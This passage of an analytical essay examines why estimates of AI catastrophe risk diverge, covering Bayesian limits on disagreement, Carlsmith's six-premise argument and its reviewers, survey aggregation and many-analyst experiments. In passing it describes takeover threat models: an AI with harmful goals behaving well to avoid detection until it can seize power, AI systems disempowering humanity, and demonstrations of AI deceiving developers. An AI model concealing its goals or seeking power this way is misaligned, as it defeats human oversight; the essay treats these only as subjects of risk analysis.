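| 1% | 2.0 | 2.2% | 5.0 |
| 3% | 5.8 | 6.5% | 8.5 |
| 10% | 18 | 18.2% | 15 |
| 34% | 45 | 18.2% | 23.7 |
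| 50% | 50 | 18.2% | 25 |

The mean answer at the Summit was 34%. If that was also the attendees' shared prior, the ceiling on their spread is 23.7 points, and the survey found 24.2. (Fifty-nine people can't divide into equal halves, but in a group of this size the difference is negligible.)

The attendees could still share a prior. The ceiling applies to the average over all the ways the world and the evidence might have turned out, and the survey shows only one of them. For example, if half the group knows the truth and half knows nothing, a 34% prior gives a spread of 33 points if a catastrophe is coming and 17 points if it isn't. The attendees' prior may also differ from their mean answer, because much of what they know is shared and could have moved them all in the same direction. A spread of 24.2 points is below the ceiling for any prior between about 37.5% and 62.5%.

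It would still be strange for a group to come so close to the ceiling, because its members would need nearly conclusive evidence between them, though no single member would have to be certain. Suppose a large group has a prior of 50%, and 85% of its members receive evidence that points the right way. Those members say 85% if the catastrophe will happen and 15% if it won't, while the rest are misled and give the opposite answer. The spread would be about 25 points, but anyone who counted the answers would know the truth. The halfway argument also works if we replace the truth with the estimate the group would reach by pooling all its evidence. The expected variance of the individual answers is then at most a quarter of the variance of this pooled estimate. For a group with a prior of 50% to have a typical spread of 24.2 points, its pooled estimate would need a standard deviation of at least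 48.4 points, which it would have if it always came out at either 1.6% or 98.4%. So if differences in evidence regularly produced a spread this wide, the attendees would practically know the answer between them, which is hard to believe about a risk with no base rate and no past cases.

Perhaps the Summit's spread was unusually wide. Suppose pooling all the evidence would move the attendees from a prior of 35% to either 10% or 60%, with equal probability. They would learn a lot but remain well short of certainty. The standard deviation of the pooled estimate is then 25 points, so the expected spread is at most 12.5 points. The variance at the Summit was 3.7 times the largest average variance this allows, and a quantity that can't be negative reaches 3.7 times its average at most 27% of the time. The Summit result would therefore be somewhat surprising under this assumption, but a single survey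 can't rule the assumption out.

### Why a single survey can't prove anyone irrational

So far, we have assumed that everyone is right about how evidence arises, such as how often the alarm goes off when there is no danger. *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism* (Molavi, 2021) considers people who apply Bayes' rule correctly but may be wrong about this. It concludes that any distribution of estimates is then consistent with Bayes' rule, if the number of possible outcomes is finite and the prior gives each of them some chance.

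Suppose ten people all start at 10%. After looking at the evidence, five say 21% and five say 99%, so the average has risen to 60%. This can happen even if everyone applied Bayes' rule correctly, because the rule only requires that the estimates each person expects to reach average to their prior. Suppose each person had expected, with a probability of 5 in 6, to find reassuring evidence that would have taken their estimate to zero. They gave a chance of 1 in 12 to the evidence that leads to 21%, and the same to the evidence that leads to 99%. The average of the estimates they expected to reach is then (21% + 99%)/12, or 10%, which matches their prior. Their mistake was about how often reassuring evidence turns up, since none of them found any.

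Molavi's proof uses the same device for the general case. It adds a piece of evidence that people think they might see but never do, and chooses its effect so that the average estimate they expect to reach equals their prior. For a yes-or-no event, only priors of 0% and 100% restrict the result, because no evidence can move a person who starts there. If we require people to be right about how often each kind of evidence occurs, the actual average estimate must equal the prior again. A later version of the paper, *Misspecified Bayesianism* (2025), concludes that testing for Bayesian updating may not be feasible in many settings.

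Mistakes of this kind could easily happen with AI. Someone might believe that researchers would rarely manage to make an AI system deceive its developers unless such systems were dangerous. If researchers can produce these demonstrations whether or not the systems are dangerous, this person will become more worried with each new paper, despite applying Bayes' rule correctly every time. Another reader who expects such papers in either case will hardly change their estimate of the risk.

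Molavi's result means that the distribution of answers in one survey can't show that the respondents reasoned badly, because some set of beliefs about the evidence would explain their answers. But those beliefs may be far-fetched. To judge whether differences in knowledge explain a disagreement, we need to find out what the respondents actually know.

### How much evidence would the differences require?

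The theorems limit the gap between coherent opinions in percentage points, so they allow almost any disagreement between small probabilities. If everyone starts at 3%, there is a 97% chance that no catastrophe is coming, and the theorems allow some people to learn this for certain while others learn nothing. The first group would then say 0% and the second 3%, a gap of 3 percentage points that is infinite in log-odds.

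A better test for small probabilities is how much evidence a person would need to move from one estimate to another. Under Bayes' rule, a person's odds after seeing some evidence are their earlier odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as likely the evidence is if the event will happen as if it won't. In the XPT, the AI experts' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and some participants said one in a million or less. Suppose that everyone started at 3%, which is odds of 0.03/0.97, or about 0.031. One in a million is odds of about 0.000001. To get from 3% to one in a million, a person must have seen evidence about 31,000 times as likely if AI will not cause extinction as if it will.

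Getting that much evidence would take 15 separate findings, each twice as likely in a safe world as in a doomed one. The findings would also have to be independent once we know which world we are in, because five articles that report the same experiment count as one finding. If each finding were ten times as likely in a safe world, a person would still need between four and five.

Suppose that 90% of the risk of extinction comes from AI systems built with today's methods, and an insider learns for certain that these methods can never produce a dangerous system. Even this remarkable discovery would only lower the insider's estimate from 3% to about 0.3%, because the other 10% of the risk would remain. To reach one in a million, the insider would have to rule out all but about one part in 30,000 of the original risk, including risks from methods that nobody has invented yet. It isn't clear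 what anyone could observe today that would do this.

Moving from 3% to 95% takes less evidence than moving from 3% to one in a million. The first requires evidence about 600 times as likely if AI will cause extinction as if it won't, and the second requires evidence about 31,000 times as likely if it won't as if it will. Evidence this strong seldom points the wrong way. If AI won't cause extinction, the chance of receiving evidence that favours extinction by a factor of 600 is at most 1 in 600. If it will, the chance of receiving evidence against extinction by a factor of 31,000 is at most 1 in 31,000. So if two people started at 3% and handled their evidence correctly, but one now says 95% and the other says one in a million, at least one of them has been very unlucky.

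The XPT's participants also had less private evidence than these numbers require, because they shared their background material and arguments. Evidence that everyone has seen can't explain a gap between people who started from the same prior. Unpublished results at AI companies could explain some of the gap, but probably few of the superforecasters who gave the lowest estimates had access to them.

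At the Summit, evidence with a likelihood ratio of about six is enough to separate the lower and upper quartiles. That amounts to two or three findings that are each twice as likely in one case as in the other. An attendee who has spent years trying to make AI models follow instructions reliably and one who has worked with governments on responses to AI incidents could easily have learned things that differ by this much. Differences in knowledge could therefore explain the gap between two typical attendees, though the ceiling makes it harder to explain the spread of the whole group this way. They are a poor explanation for the differences of many orders of magnitude in the XPT.

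### Disagreement that everyone knows about

People can also learn from each other's answers. Suppose two experts again start from a prior of 10%, and each runs their own alarm test. The tests are equally reliable, and their errors are unrelated. One expert's alarm goes off, so she says 31%, while the other's stays silent, so he says 2.7%. Once they hear each other's numbers, each can work out what the other saw without discussing the tests. One alarm and one silence cancel out, so both return to 10%.

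Robert Aumann proved a general version of this in 1976. Under his agreement theorem, people who share a prior must have equal estimates if those estimates are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on without end. Arieli and colleagues restate the theorem in a way that shows why. Suppose it is common knowledge that one expert says 30% and another says 5%. Then both can recognise a set of circumstances in which one always says 30% and the other always says 5%. Since both are calibrated, a catastrophe must follow in 30% of these circumstances and also in 5% of them, which is impossible.

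Full common knowledge is rare, but Arieli and colleagues prove that people who nearly have it must also nearly agree. Suppose one expert answers 60% half the time, and another answers 20% half the time. If both are coherent, the theorem implies that in at least 20% of all cases, the first expert says 60% and the second doesn't say 20%. So when the first expert says 60%, she can be at most 60% sure that her colleague is saying 20%.

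AI experts have disagreed for years, even though their estimates are public and many of them know each other. This may not conflict with the theorem, which applies to what people believe after taking account of everyone else's views. A survey may instead record their independent impressions. Two experts could privately agree after hearing each other's numbers and still give different answers to a survey that asks for their own view of the arguments.

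Differences in knowledge are a less natural explanation for the disagreement in the XPT. Its participants exchanged arguments as well as forecasts, and a person who hears a new argument can change her independent impression without deferring to anyone. If differences in knowledge had caused most of the disagreement, months of debate should have removed much of it, but it hardly shrank. The participants may have doubted each other's competence or honesty. The theorem would then apply less well, since a forecast is informative only if the listener trusts how the speaker arrived at it. But a person who dismisses a colleague's forecast for this reason thinks that the colleague reasons badly. If disagreement survives a full exchange of evidence, the main remaining explanations are that at least some people are reasoning imperfectly or that they started from different priors.

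People with different priors may both be rational. *A Note on Bayesian Rationality and Correlated Equilibrium* (2015) describes the long dispute over this question. Leonard Savage, who did much to found modern Bayesian decision theory, accepted that "two reasonable individuals faced with the same evidence" might have different degrees of confidence in the same claim. Aumann generally supported the assumption of a common prior but acknowledged that it "is not a tautological consequence of the Bayesian approach". The economist Stephen Morris went further and argued that it makes little sense to let people have their own beliefs but insist that they start with the same ones. If Savage and Morris are right, two experts could share all their evidence about AI, make no mistakes and still disagree about the risk.

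## What spread results when each person builds their own model of the risk?

Two people's priors can be far apart even if both use Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance that something happens next time as (k+1)/(n+2) if it happened in k of n past cases. Suppose one person counts a hundred major inventions, none of which ended humanity, and gets 1/102, or about 1%. The other thinks advanced AI is more like a new and more intelligent species. The only case she can think of is our own, which went badly for the species we came to dominate, so she gets 2/3, or 67%.

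Both comparisons have weaknesses. Earlier inventions didn't make plans, and *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) lists problems with the comparison between species. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also had no say in how humans evolved, whereas people can shape the AI systems they build.

If people could observe outcomes regularly, the choice of comparison would soon make little difference. Suppose they observed a thousand comparable trials, 20 of which ended in disaster. Adding those trials to each person's cases would bring the two estimates to 1.9% and 2.2%. Without such trials, the two people's odds may still differ by a factor of about 200.

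### How the same evidence can push people apart

Danenberg (2026) proves in *Bayesian Polarization* that the same evidence can move two people in opposite directions when they hold beliefs about several questions at once. This cannot happen with a single question if both people agree on how likely the evidence is under each answer.

The paper's example is about economic and immigration policy, but it works equally well for AI. Suppose two researchers each estimate the chance that the goals of advanced AI are hard to control, and the chance that humanity would be unable to stop a system that escaped control. The optimist puts each chance at 37.5%, and the pessimist puts each at 62.5%. A new finding then convinces both researchers that the two problems have the same cause, so either both are hard or neither is. The finding doesn't favor either possibility.

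| Chance that | Optimist before | Optimist after | Pessimist before | Pessimist after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| control is hard | 37.5% | 25% | 62.5% | 75% |
| stopping an escaped system is hard | 37.5% | 25% | 62.5% | 75% |
| both are hard | 12.5% | 25% | 37.5% | 75% |

The optimist had thought "neither" three times as likely as "both", and the pessimist had thought the reverse. Ruling out the mixed cases doesn't change either person's ratio. Their estimates on each separate question have moved in opposite directions, without either person making a mistake.

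If a catastrophe requires both problems to be hard, the last row gives each researcher's estimate of its probability. Both estimates doubled, and the gap between them grew from 25 to 50 percentage points, or from 1.4 to 2.2 in log-odds. Danenberg finds that when people multiply the dimensions together, as here, one piece of evidence can move their estimates in opposite directions, but this polarization can't last as evidence accumulates. A gap between their estimates can last. If every later finding only confirmed that the two problems go together, the researchers would stay at 25% and 75%.

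People's separate beliefs can stay polarized only if some other state of the world would produce exactly the same evidence as the true one. AI may well meet this condition for some time. Carlsmith points out that a system with harmful long-term goals could behave well long after its release, because seizing power too early would risk detection. Its behaviour would then look the same as a safe system's. A researcher who expects such patience will learn little from years without an incident, while one who finds it far-fetched will be reassured.

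### Six steps with three possible answers

Many people estimate the risk by breaking it into steps and multiplying their probabilities. Suppose a catastrophe requires six things to happen, and each person gives each step, assuming the earlier ones have happened, a probability of 40%, 60% or 80%. Someone who says 40% every time gets a total of 0.4%, someone who always says 60% gets 4.7%, and someone who always says 80% gets 26%. Anyone who mixes these answers gets a total between 0.4% and 26%.

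The typical spread depends on whether each person's answers are correlated across steps. If the three answers are equally common at every step, the natural logarithm of one answer has a standard deviation of 0.284. If each person's six answers are unrelated, the logarithm of the total has a standard deviation of 0.284 × √6, or 0.70. That corresponds to a factor of 2, so totals typically run from about 1.8% to 7.4%. If each person gives the same answer at every step, the deviations add up in full, so the standard deviation is 0.284 × 6, or 1.7. That corresponds to a factor of 5.5, and totals typically run from 0.7% to 20%.

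One person in 729 would arrive at a total of 0.4% in the first case, compared with one in three in the second. Yet a survey that asked about one step at a time would get the same mix of answers from both groups.

Real people are probably somewhere in between. If the logarithms of any two of a person's answers have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation becomes 0.284 × √(6(1+5ρ)). Even weak consistency across a person's answers therefore widens the spread noticeably, since a correlation of only 0.3 raises the typical factor from 2 to 3.

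Temperament can make one person's estimates consistently high or low. A comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI* notes that some people are more optimistic in general, which makes their absolute estimates hard to compare, and suggests that relative levels of risk are less affected. A belief that bears on several steps can also make estimates consistent. Someone who expects AI to improve very fast should also expect less time to learn from early failures and less chance of containing a later one. This person's estimates will all be high, but for a reason that others can examine.

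Modest disagreement about each step still can't explain the most extreme estimates in the XPT. In the six-step example, the highest total is only 64 times the lowest. To reach one in a million with six steps, a person has to give the steps an average probability of 10%.

### Carlsmith's argument and its reviewers

The best-known estimate of this kind is Carlsmith's. He wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and gave probabilities for six premises about what will happen by 2070, each assuming that the earlier ones are true:

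1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform people at important tasks, make plans and understand how power works (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build such systems so that they don't seek power in unintended ways than to build attractive ones that do (40%).
4. Some of these systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage (65%).
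5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. The loss is an existential catastrophe (95%).

The product is about 5%. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

Open Philanthropy asked other people to review the argument and give their own probabilities. The philosopher David Thorstad put the total at 0.00002%, or one in five million, which is 250,000 times lower than the original 5%. His total is equivalent to an average of about 8% per premise, compared with about 61% for Carlsmith's. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Thorstad argues that the case for this danger needs a strong version of instrumental convergence, in which power is the sub-goal that AI systems share. He thinks the leading defences don't establish a strong enough version. Anyone who shares this doubt has reason to give low probabilities to premises 3, 4 and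 5, so a very low total doesn't require six separate objections.

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later collected reviews from 21 superforecasters, whose median estimate of the total risk was 1%. They differed sharply from Carlsmith on the later premises, with medians of 25% for premise 4, 5% for premise 5 and 40% for premise 6. The disagreement about premise 5, whether AI systems could take power from nearly everyone, mattered most because it changes the total risk by a factor of 8. The other two disagreements each change it by a factor of about 2.5.

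These three medians multiply to 0.5%, so the product would be below the group's median total even if everyone were certain of the first three premises. This may not be an error, because the median total can be higher than the product of the medians when different people give the low answers on different steps. But it means one can't reconstruct a group's typical view by multiplying its medians.

Carlsmith's own answers were unstable too. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the total ran from about 1% to 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind. This second range spans 2.4 in log-odds, compared with 1.8 between the lower and upper quartiles at the Summit on Existential Security. A full range covers more than the middle half, so the two measures aren't equivalent, but one careful person's estimate varied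 about as much as typical attendees differed from each other.

He also warns that when people estimate a later premise, they may fail to imagine having learned that the earlier ones were true. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that six steps all have a probability of 80% or all have a probability of 40%. She would put any single step at 60%, and multiplying six of these gives 4.7%. But the correct total is 13.3%, the average of 26.2% (six steps at 80%) and 0.4% (six steps at 40%). If the first five steps had happened, she would have good reason to think the probabilities were 80%, and should put the last step at 79%. Two people with the same beliefs could therefore differ by a factor of almost three because only one of them updated along the way.

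If people hesitate to give very high probabilities, each extra step in the model also lowers the total. Someone who gives every step 60% gets 22% from three steps and 4.7% from six. Carlsmith checked his answer with a three-step version and again got about 5%, but he was already used to thinking in six steps, so this check couldn't remove the problem. He adds that using fewer steps can hide how many things must go wrong.

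### Mixing different people's answers

The same arithmetic was behind a 2022 dispute about how to summarise expert opinion. The Future Fund, a philanthropy, put the chance of a catastrophe at about 15% if advanced AI was built, and had offered prizes for essays that would change its view. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates's best estimate was 1.6% for a catastrophe from AI that escapes human control.

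Bates asked 42 readers of online forums for their probabilities on steps similar to the six above. He then simulated 5,000 estimates, picking a respondent at random for each step and using their answer. About half of the estimates were below 3%, and about 5% were above 50%. The 1.6% is the geometric mean of the odds, which is equivalent to averaging the log-odds. The ordinary mean was 9.6%.

Low totals are common because the probabilities of the steps are multiplied, so a high one can't make up for a low one. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% give 1.3%, and adding a sixth step that is certain leaves the total at 1.3%. Bates concludes that we probably live in a world where the risk is low, and that this is hard to see from an average.

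The method comes from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why we see no alien civilisations. If a coin toss decided whether there were ten billion civilisations or none, the average would be five billion, but finding none would be unsurprising. The average is a poor guide there because the question is whether any civilisations exist. The probability of a catastrophe, however, is the average of the possible risks. If there is an even chance that the risk is zero and an even chance that it is 20%, the probability is 10%. Critics objected on these grounds that 9.6% was the better betting estimate. Bates saw some merit in both averages but thought the distribution mattered more than either.

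The other main objection was to mixing answers from different respondents. One critic imagined Aida, who gives each of the six steps a 10% probability, and Bjorn, who gives each 99%. Their total risks are one in a million and 94%. If we trust them equally on the whole question, we should put the risk at 47%. If we instead pick at random between their answers at each step, the average total is only 2.6%, and a typical mixture, with three answers from each, gives 0.1%. Mixing treats Aida and Bjorn as if they disagreed about six unrelated matters, although they more likely have one disagreement that affects every step.

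When Bates multiplied each survey respondent's own answers, the ordinary mean was 17.3%. Mixing answers from different respondents had produced a mean just over half as large. The six-step example shows a difference in the same direction: the average total is 10.4% if each person gives one answer throughout and 4.7% if the answers are unrelated. Respondents seem to have been fairly consistent optimists or pessimists, a pattern that the simulation largely erased by mixing their answers, though skipped questions may also have affected the survey result.

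Both mixed and unmixed totals describe what the respondents believe. Bates treats them as a distribution over possible worlds, which requires assuming that opinion is spread in roughly the same way as the truth might be. The essay acknowledges that relying on the survey is a weakness.

One of its results agrees with the superforecasters' reviews. In both cases, people disagreed most about a late step that is unlike anything anyone has observed. Respondents who called themselves experts differed from the others mainly on whether humanity could stop a misbehaving system. The experts put the chance of failure at about three in four, while the others put it at about one in two.

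### When there are several routes to disaster

A chain of steps describes only one way for things to go wrong. Carlsmith accepts that his premises give a lower bound even for the risk from power-seeking AI. He would add a percentage point or two for cases they leave out, such as somebody building a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. Nate Soares, one of the reviewers, objected that it might be more natural to think of the risk as having many routes, any of which would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

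Adding routes raises everyone's estimate, but its effect on the spread again depends on consistency. Suppose there are five routes to catastrophe, each with six steps, and completing any one route is enough to cause it. For simplicity, assume each person treats the routes as independent, so someone who gives each route a probability of p has a total estimate of 1−(1−p)^5.

| Routes and answers | Average estimate | Standard deviation, points | Standard deviation, log-odds |
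|---|---|---|---|
| one route, unrelated answers | 4.7% | 3.4 | 0.7 |
| one route, same answer throughout | 10.4% | 11.3 | 1.8 |
| five routes, unrelated answers | 21% | 6.3 | 0.4 |
| five routes, same answer throughout | 34% | 32 | 2.1 |

If a person's answers are unrelated to each other, high estimates for some routes offset low ones for others, and the spread in log-odds falls by almost half. If people are consistent, this offsetting doesn't happen, and the three possible totals are 2%, 21% and 78%, even though these people never differ by more than 40 percentage points on any step.

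People who reason separately, differ moderately about each step and tend towards optimism or pessimism could produce a spread as wide as the Summit's 24 points. Such a spread therefore doesn't require carelessness or extreme views about any particular step. The number of routes here is arbitrary, so this result doesn't show that the attendees reasoned this way.

People can also disagree about which outcome requires a long chain of conditions. Another reviewer of Carlsmith's draft thought its framing pushed estimates down, and preferred to ask how humanity could reach a state in which a catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Someone who thinks safety requires six things to go right, and gives each a 60% chance, puts the chance of safety at 4.7% and of catastrophe at 95%. Someone who thinks catastrophe requires six things to go wrong, and gives each the same 60%, puts the chance of catastrophe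 at 5%. These happen to be the highest and lowest answers at the Summit.

### Bias, information and noise

Experts disagree partly because they use different models, but also because people misread evidence, forget things and turn vague hunches into numbers inconsistently. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) separates three components of forecasts. *Bias* is a group's systematic tendency to forecast too high or too low. *Information* is the variation in forecasts that tracks what happens, and *noise* is the remaining variation.

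They illustrate this with a forecaster who has to predict whether two fair coins will both land heads. If she knows nothing else, she should say 25%. If she wrongly believes that heads comes up 60% of the time, she says 36%, and the extra 11 percentage points are bias. If someone tells her the result of one toss, she says 0% or 50% depending on the result, and this variation is information. Suppose instead that someone tells her the results of two tosses, but one of them comes from a different game without her knowing. She will say 100% after two heads and 0% otherwise. The variance of her forecasts is 0.1875, of which 0.0625 is information and 0.125, or two thirds, is noise.

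Satopää and colleagues applied the model to a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of people forecast hundreds of events, such as whether Serbia would become a candidate for EU membership. Training in probability, working in teams and grouping the best forecasters together each improved accuracy, mainly by reducing noise. This was true even of the training, which was partly designed to reduce bias.

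To test their method, they simulated forecasters who resembled the tournament's untrained individuals. On the model's scale, these forecasters had an information variance of 0.20 and a noise variance of 1.00, so noise made up five sixths of the variation in how they read the evidence. Their readings barely correlated with each other, so nearly all of this variation would appear as disagreement between people.

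If everyone's answer without noise would be 10%, the model implies that noise of this size would spread the middle half of the actual answers from about 2% to 30%. That range is 3.0 wide in log-odds, compared with 1.8 at the Summit. Under this model, a group with no real disagreement could therefore have a wider spread of answers than AI safety leaders have.

The comparison is loose. The tournament data came from questions that stayed open for at most 180 days, and the main analysis used forecasts made 30 days before the outcome was known. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, warns that even excellent forecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions. People who have thought about AI risk for years may make less noisy estimates than untrained volunteers, though Carlsmith's changes of mood suggest their estimates still contain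 some noise.

Noise in this sense includes more than carelessness. The model gives a whole group a single level of bias, so if one member is always more pessimistic than the rest for reasons unrelated to the outcomes, the difference counts as noise. Differences between priors could therefore look just like random error. Separating bias from noise requires forecasts of many events, and Satopää and colleagues consider it difficult, "arguably impossible", for a single one. For AI catastrophe, researchers could at least ask the same people again after a few months. Answers that changed without new evidence would reveal some of the noise, while stable differences would more likely come from priors and models.

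*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, a later paper by Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, finds that simple averaging improves forecasts almost entirely by reducing noise. The average of many catastrophe estimates should therefore be less noisy than any one person's estimate, but averaging can't remove a mistake that most of the group shares.

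## How far apart do independent analysts land, and what does contact between them change?

Researchers who estimate AI risk often know each other's numbers, so surveys of them can't show how much they would disagree if they had worked alone. Many-analyst experiments come closer to measuring independent disagreement, because the organisers give several teams the same data and question, and each team works out an answer without seeing the others'.

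### Twenty-nine answers to a question about football

Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, asked 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The teams had data on 2,053 players and 3,147 referees. Each reported an odds ratio, the odds of a red card for a dark-skinned player divided by the odds for a light-skinned player. The results ranged from 0.89, meaning slightly lower odds for dark-skinned players, to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine didn't.

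The teams' results are close together compared with forecasts about AI, though people often cite them as an example of wide disagreement. The logarithm of an odds ratio is a distance in log-odds, so both spreads can be measured on the same scale. Suppose a light-skinned player gets a red card in 0.4% of games. The middle half of the teams, with odds ratios from 1.21 to 1.39, would put the figure for a dark-skinned player between 0.48% and 0.56%. Those estimates are 0.14 apart in log-odds, compared with 1.8 at the Summit on Existential Security. The lowest and highest teams are 1.2 apart, compared with 5.9 at the Summit. The highest results were the least certain. The team that reported an odds ratio of 2.93 gave a 95% confidence interval from 0.11 to 79.

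Teams with more expertise didn't agree more closely. The nine teams with more statistical training and teaching experience got results that varied as much as those of the other twenty. Teams whose methods other analysts rated more highly also disagreed about as much as the rest. The team leaders' beliefs before they saw the data correlated only weakly with their results (0.14), and that correlation could easily be chance.

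An ambiguous question caused part of the spread. Some teams compared the two groups of players directly. Others tried to isolate referees' bias by adjusting for differences such as a player's position, since defenders may commit more fouls. The two approaches answer different questions, which can have different correct answers. For the second question alone, 486 defensible versions of the analysis give odds ratios with a standard deviation of 0.06, compared with 0.45 across the 29 teams. Two very high results account for most of the 0.45. The 486 versions include only the choices their programmer thought of, so real teams would probably disagree more than these versions do.

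The published results weren't fully independent either. After the first round, the teams commented on each other's methods and could change their own. Later, one team leader noticed that adjusting for a player's league and club might explain why some teams had found no significant effect. The data listed only each player's current club, even though players change clubs. Silberzahn and his colleagues therefore asked the ten teams that had made this adjustment to rerun their analysis without it, and let them choose which version to report. After all this contact, the teams' estimates still ranged from 0.89 to 2.93.

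### Larger experiments

Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, gave 73 teams survey data from 31 countries and asked whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. All the researchers who finished became co-authors whatever they found, so they had little reason to chase striking results. They ran 1,253 statistical models between them. About a quarter of the estimates showed a significant negative effect and 17% a significant positive one, while the rest showed no clear effect. In their written conclusions, the teams rejected the hypothesis 54 times, supported it 23 times and called it untestable with these data 12 times. (Some teams gave two conclusions.)

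Breznau and his colleagues recorded 107 decisions that at least three teams had made, such as which countries to include. These decisions explained only 2.6% of the variance in the numerical results. The researchers' expertise and prior beliefs explained at most 1.2%, and about 95% remained unexplained.

The other 95% could still have come from the analysts' decisions rather than chance. As a benchmark, Breznau and colleagues also simulated 2,304 analyses, and 23 decisions explained just over 16% of the variation among them. Simulated analyses of one dataset differ only in their decisions, so the decisions must have caused all of the variation. But decisions can interact, and a model that mostly adds up separate effects will miss this. For example, leaving out one country may matter a lot with one measure of immigration and hardly at all with another.

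Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objects that the teams were testing several hypotheses. The data contained at least two measures of immigration and six of policy support, on matters as different as jobs, healthcare and housing. If immigration affected support for one policy but not another, part of the spread would reflect real differences. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answer that they wanted to recreate a common situation in social science, where researchers have a given hypothesis and some data that seem suitable for testing it, rather than find the best test. AI surveys leave similar room for interpretation, as the Summit's question about disempowerment did.

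In 2020, the NARPS project gave brain scans to 70 teams and asked them to answer yes or no to nine hypotheses about whether particular regions responded during a decision task. According to figures in *The Failure of Blobology*, the share of teams answering yes ranged from about 6% to 84% across the hypotheses. But *Go Figure* points out that the brain maps behind these answers agreed much better. A yes or no answer requires a cutoff, and two teams with nearly identical maps can fall on opposite sides of it. Catastrophe estimates avoid this problem as long as surveys report the numbers themselves.

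Other fields have produced similar results. Breznau and his colleagues mention an experiment by Albert Menkveld and colleagues in which 164 teams also differed widely. Menkveld calls this variation a "non-standard error", because the usual standard error covers only chance differences between samples, not differences between researchers. Experience may matter more in some fields than in others. A paper on a brain-imaging experiment that used near-infrared light is titled *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience*.

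In all these experiments, the teams had data that bore directly on the question. People who estimate AI risk share a literature, but they have no data as direct as the red card counts in the football study. If they reasoned independently, they should disagree more than the analysts in that study did, though we can't tell from these experiments how much more.

### What a correlation hides

AI researchers also read the same papers and learn from the same people, which makes their estimates correlate. Let σ² be the variance of one person's estimate across all the ways that person's reading and reasoning might have gone. Let ρ be the correlation between any two people's estimates. If ρ isn't negative, we can write each estimate as

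estimate = μ + C + e

Here μ is a constant, C is a deviation that the whole group shares, and e is the person's own deviation. C has a variance of ρσ² and e has a variance of (1−ρ)σ². Subtracting the group's mean from each estimate removes μ and C, because they are the same for everyone. Only the differences in e remain, so

expected variance within the group = σ²(1−ρ)

If the correlation between experts' errors is 0.75, the spread of answers in a survey reflects only a quarter of the variance in those errors, and therefore half of the standard deviation. The other three quarters of the variance comes from errors the experts share, which shift all their answers by the same amount and so don't affect the spread.

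If the Summit's answers roughly follow a bell curve in log-odds, their interquartile range of 1.8 implies a standard deviation of about 1.3. The table shows how far the average of 59 such answers would typically be from the truth, assuming that μ is correct and all of C is error.

| Correlation between two people | Visible standard deviation, as a share of σ | Typical error of the group's average, as a factor in the odds |
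|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.2 |
| 0.25 | 87% | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 71% | 3.8 |
| 0.75 | 50% | 10 |
| 0.9 | 32% | 55 |

Every row is consistent with the same survey. With a correlation of 0.75, a group that settles around 25% could easily have settled around 3% or 77% if its shared reading had been different. C need not be an error, since a sound argument that everyone has read would also shift their estimates together and leave the same spread.

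### When people see each other's answers

Herding is one way for estimates to become correlated. Suppose everyone writes down an answer, sees the group's average and moves halfway towards it. The standard deviation halves but the average stays the same, so the group appears to agree much more even though its average is no more accurate. In a 2011 experiment by Jan Lorenz and colleagues, seeing other people's answers to factual questions similarly narrowed the spread without making the group more accurate.

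It is worse if everyone moves towards one person. Suppose a prominent researcher gives an estimate first, and everyone else moves halfway towards it. The spread among the others halves, as before, but half of the first speaker's error stays in the average, however many people join in. Someone who sees only the final answers can't tell this case from the previous one.

Contact can also help, especially when people exchange reasons. In the intelligence tournament that Satopää and his colleagues studied, teamwork made forecasts more accurate, mainly by reducing noise. Joaquin Navajas and colleagues found in 2018 that a crowd answered general-knowledge questions more accurately when its members first discussed them in groups of five. Each group could correct its members' mistakes, while the groups stayed independent of each other.

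In the football experiment, Silberzahn and colleagues repeatedly asked the team leaders how likely they thought it was that referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players, on a scale from −2 to 2. The standard deviation of their answers rose from 0.84 at the start to 1.20 by the time they had finished their separate analyses. After they discussed everyone's results, it fell to 0.70, while the mean moved only from 0.61 to 0.75.

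This convergence may reflect learning rather than herding, since each team leader could now see and check 28 other analyses. For example, when one team found that five outliers strongly affected its results, other teams tested whether the same was true of theirs and found that it wasn't. Published positions may be harder to change than beliefs. The teams in the immigration experiment could revise their models after seeing everyone's results, but none did.

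### Two months of argument about AI

The XPT's experts and superforecasters often agreed about the near future, though they hardly converged on extinction risk despite the rewards for persuasion. The superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, so both groups were at least five years too late, and the gap between their forecasts did not reveal this shared error.

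Some readers suspected that the superforecasters hadn't had enough time to absorb the arguments about AI, so the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller, more intensive project in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI spent eight weeks reading, debating online and talking in pairs on video calls. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The typical sceptic put in 80 hours and the typical concerned participant 31. They estimated the probability that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

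| Group | Median before | Median after | Range before | Range after |
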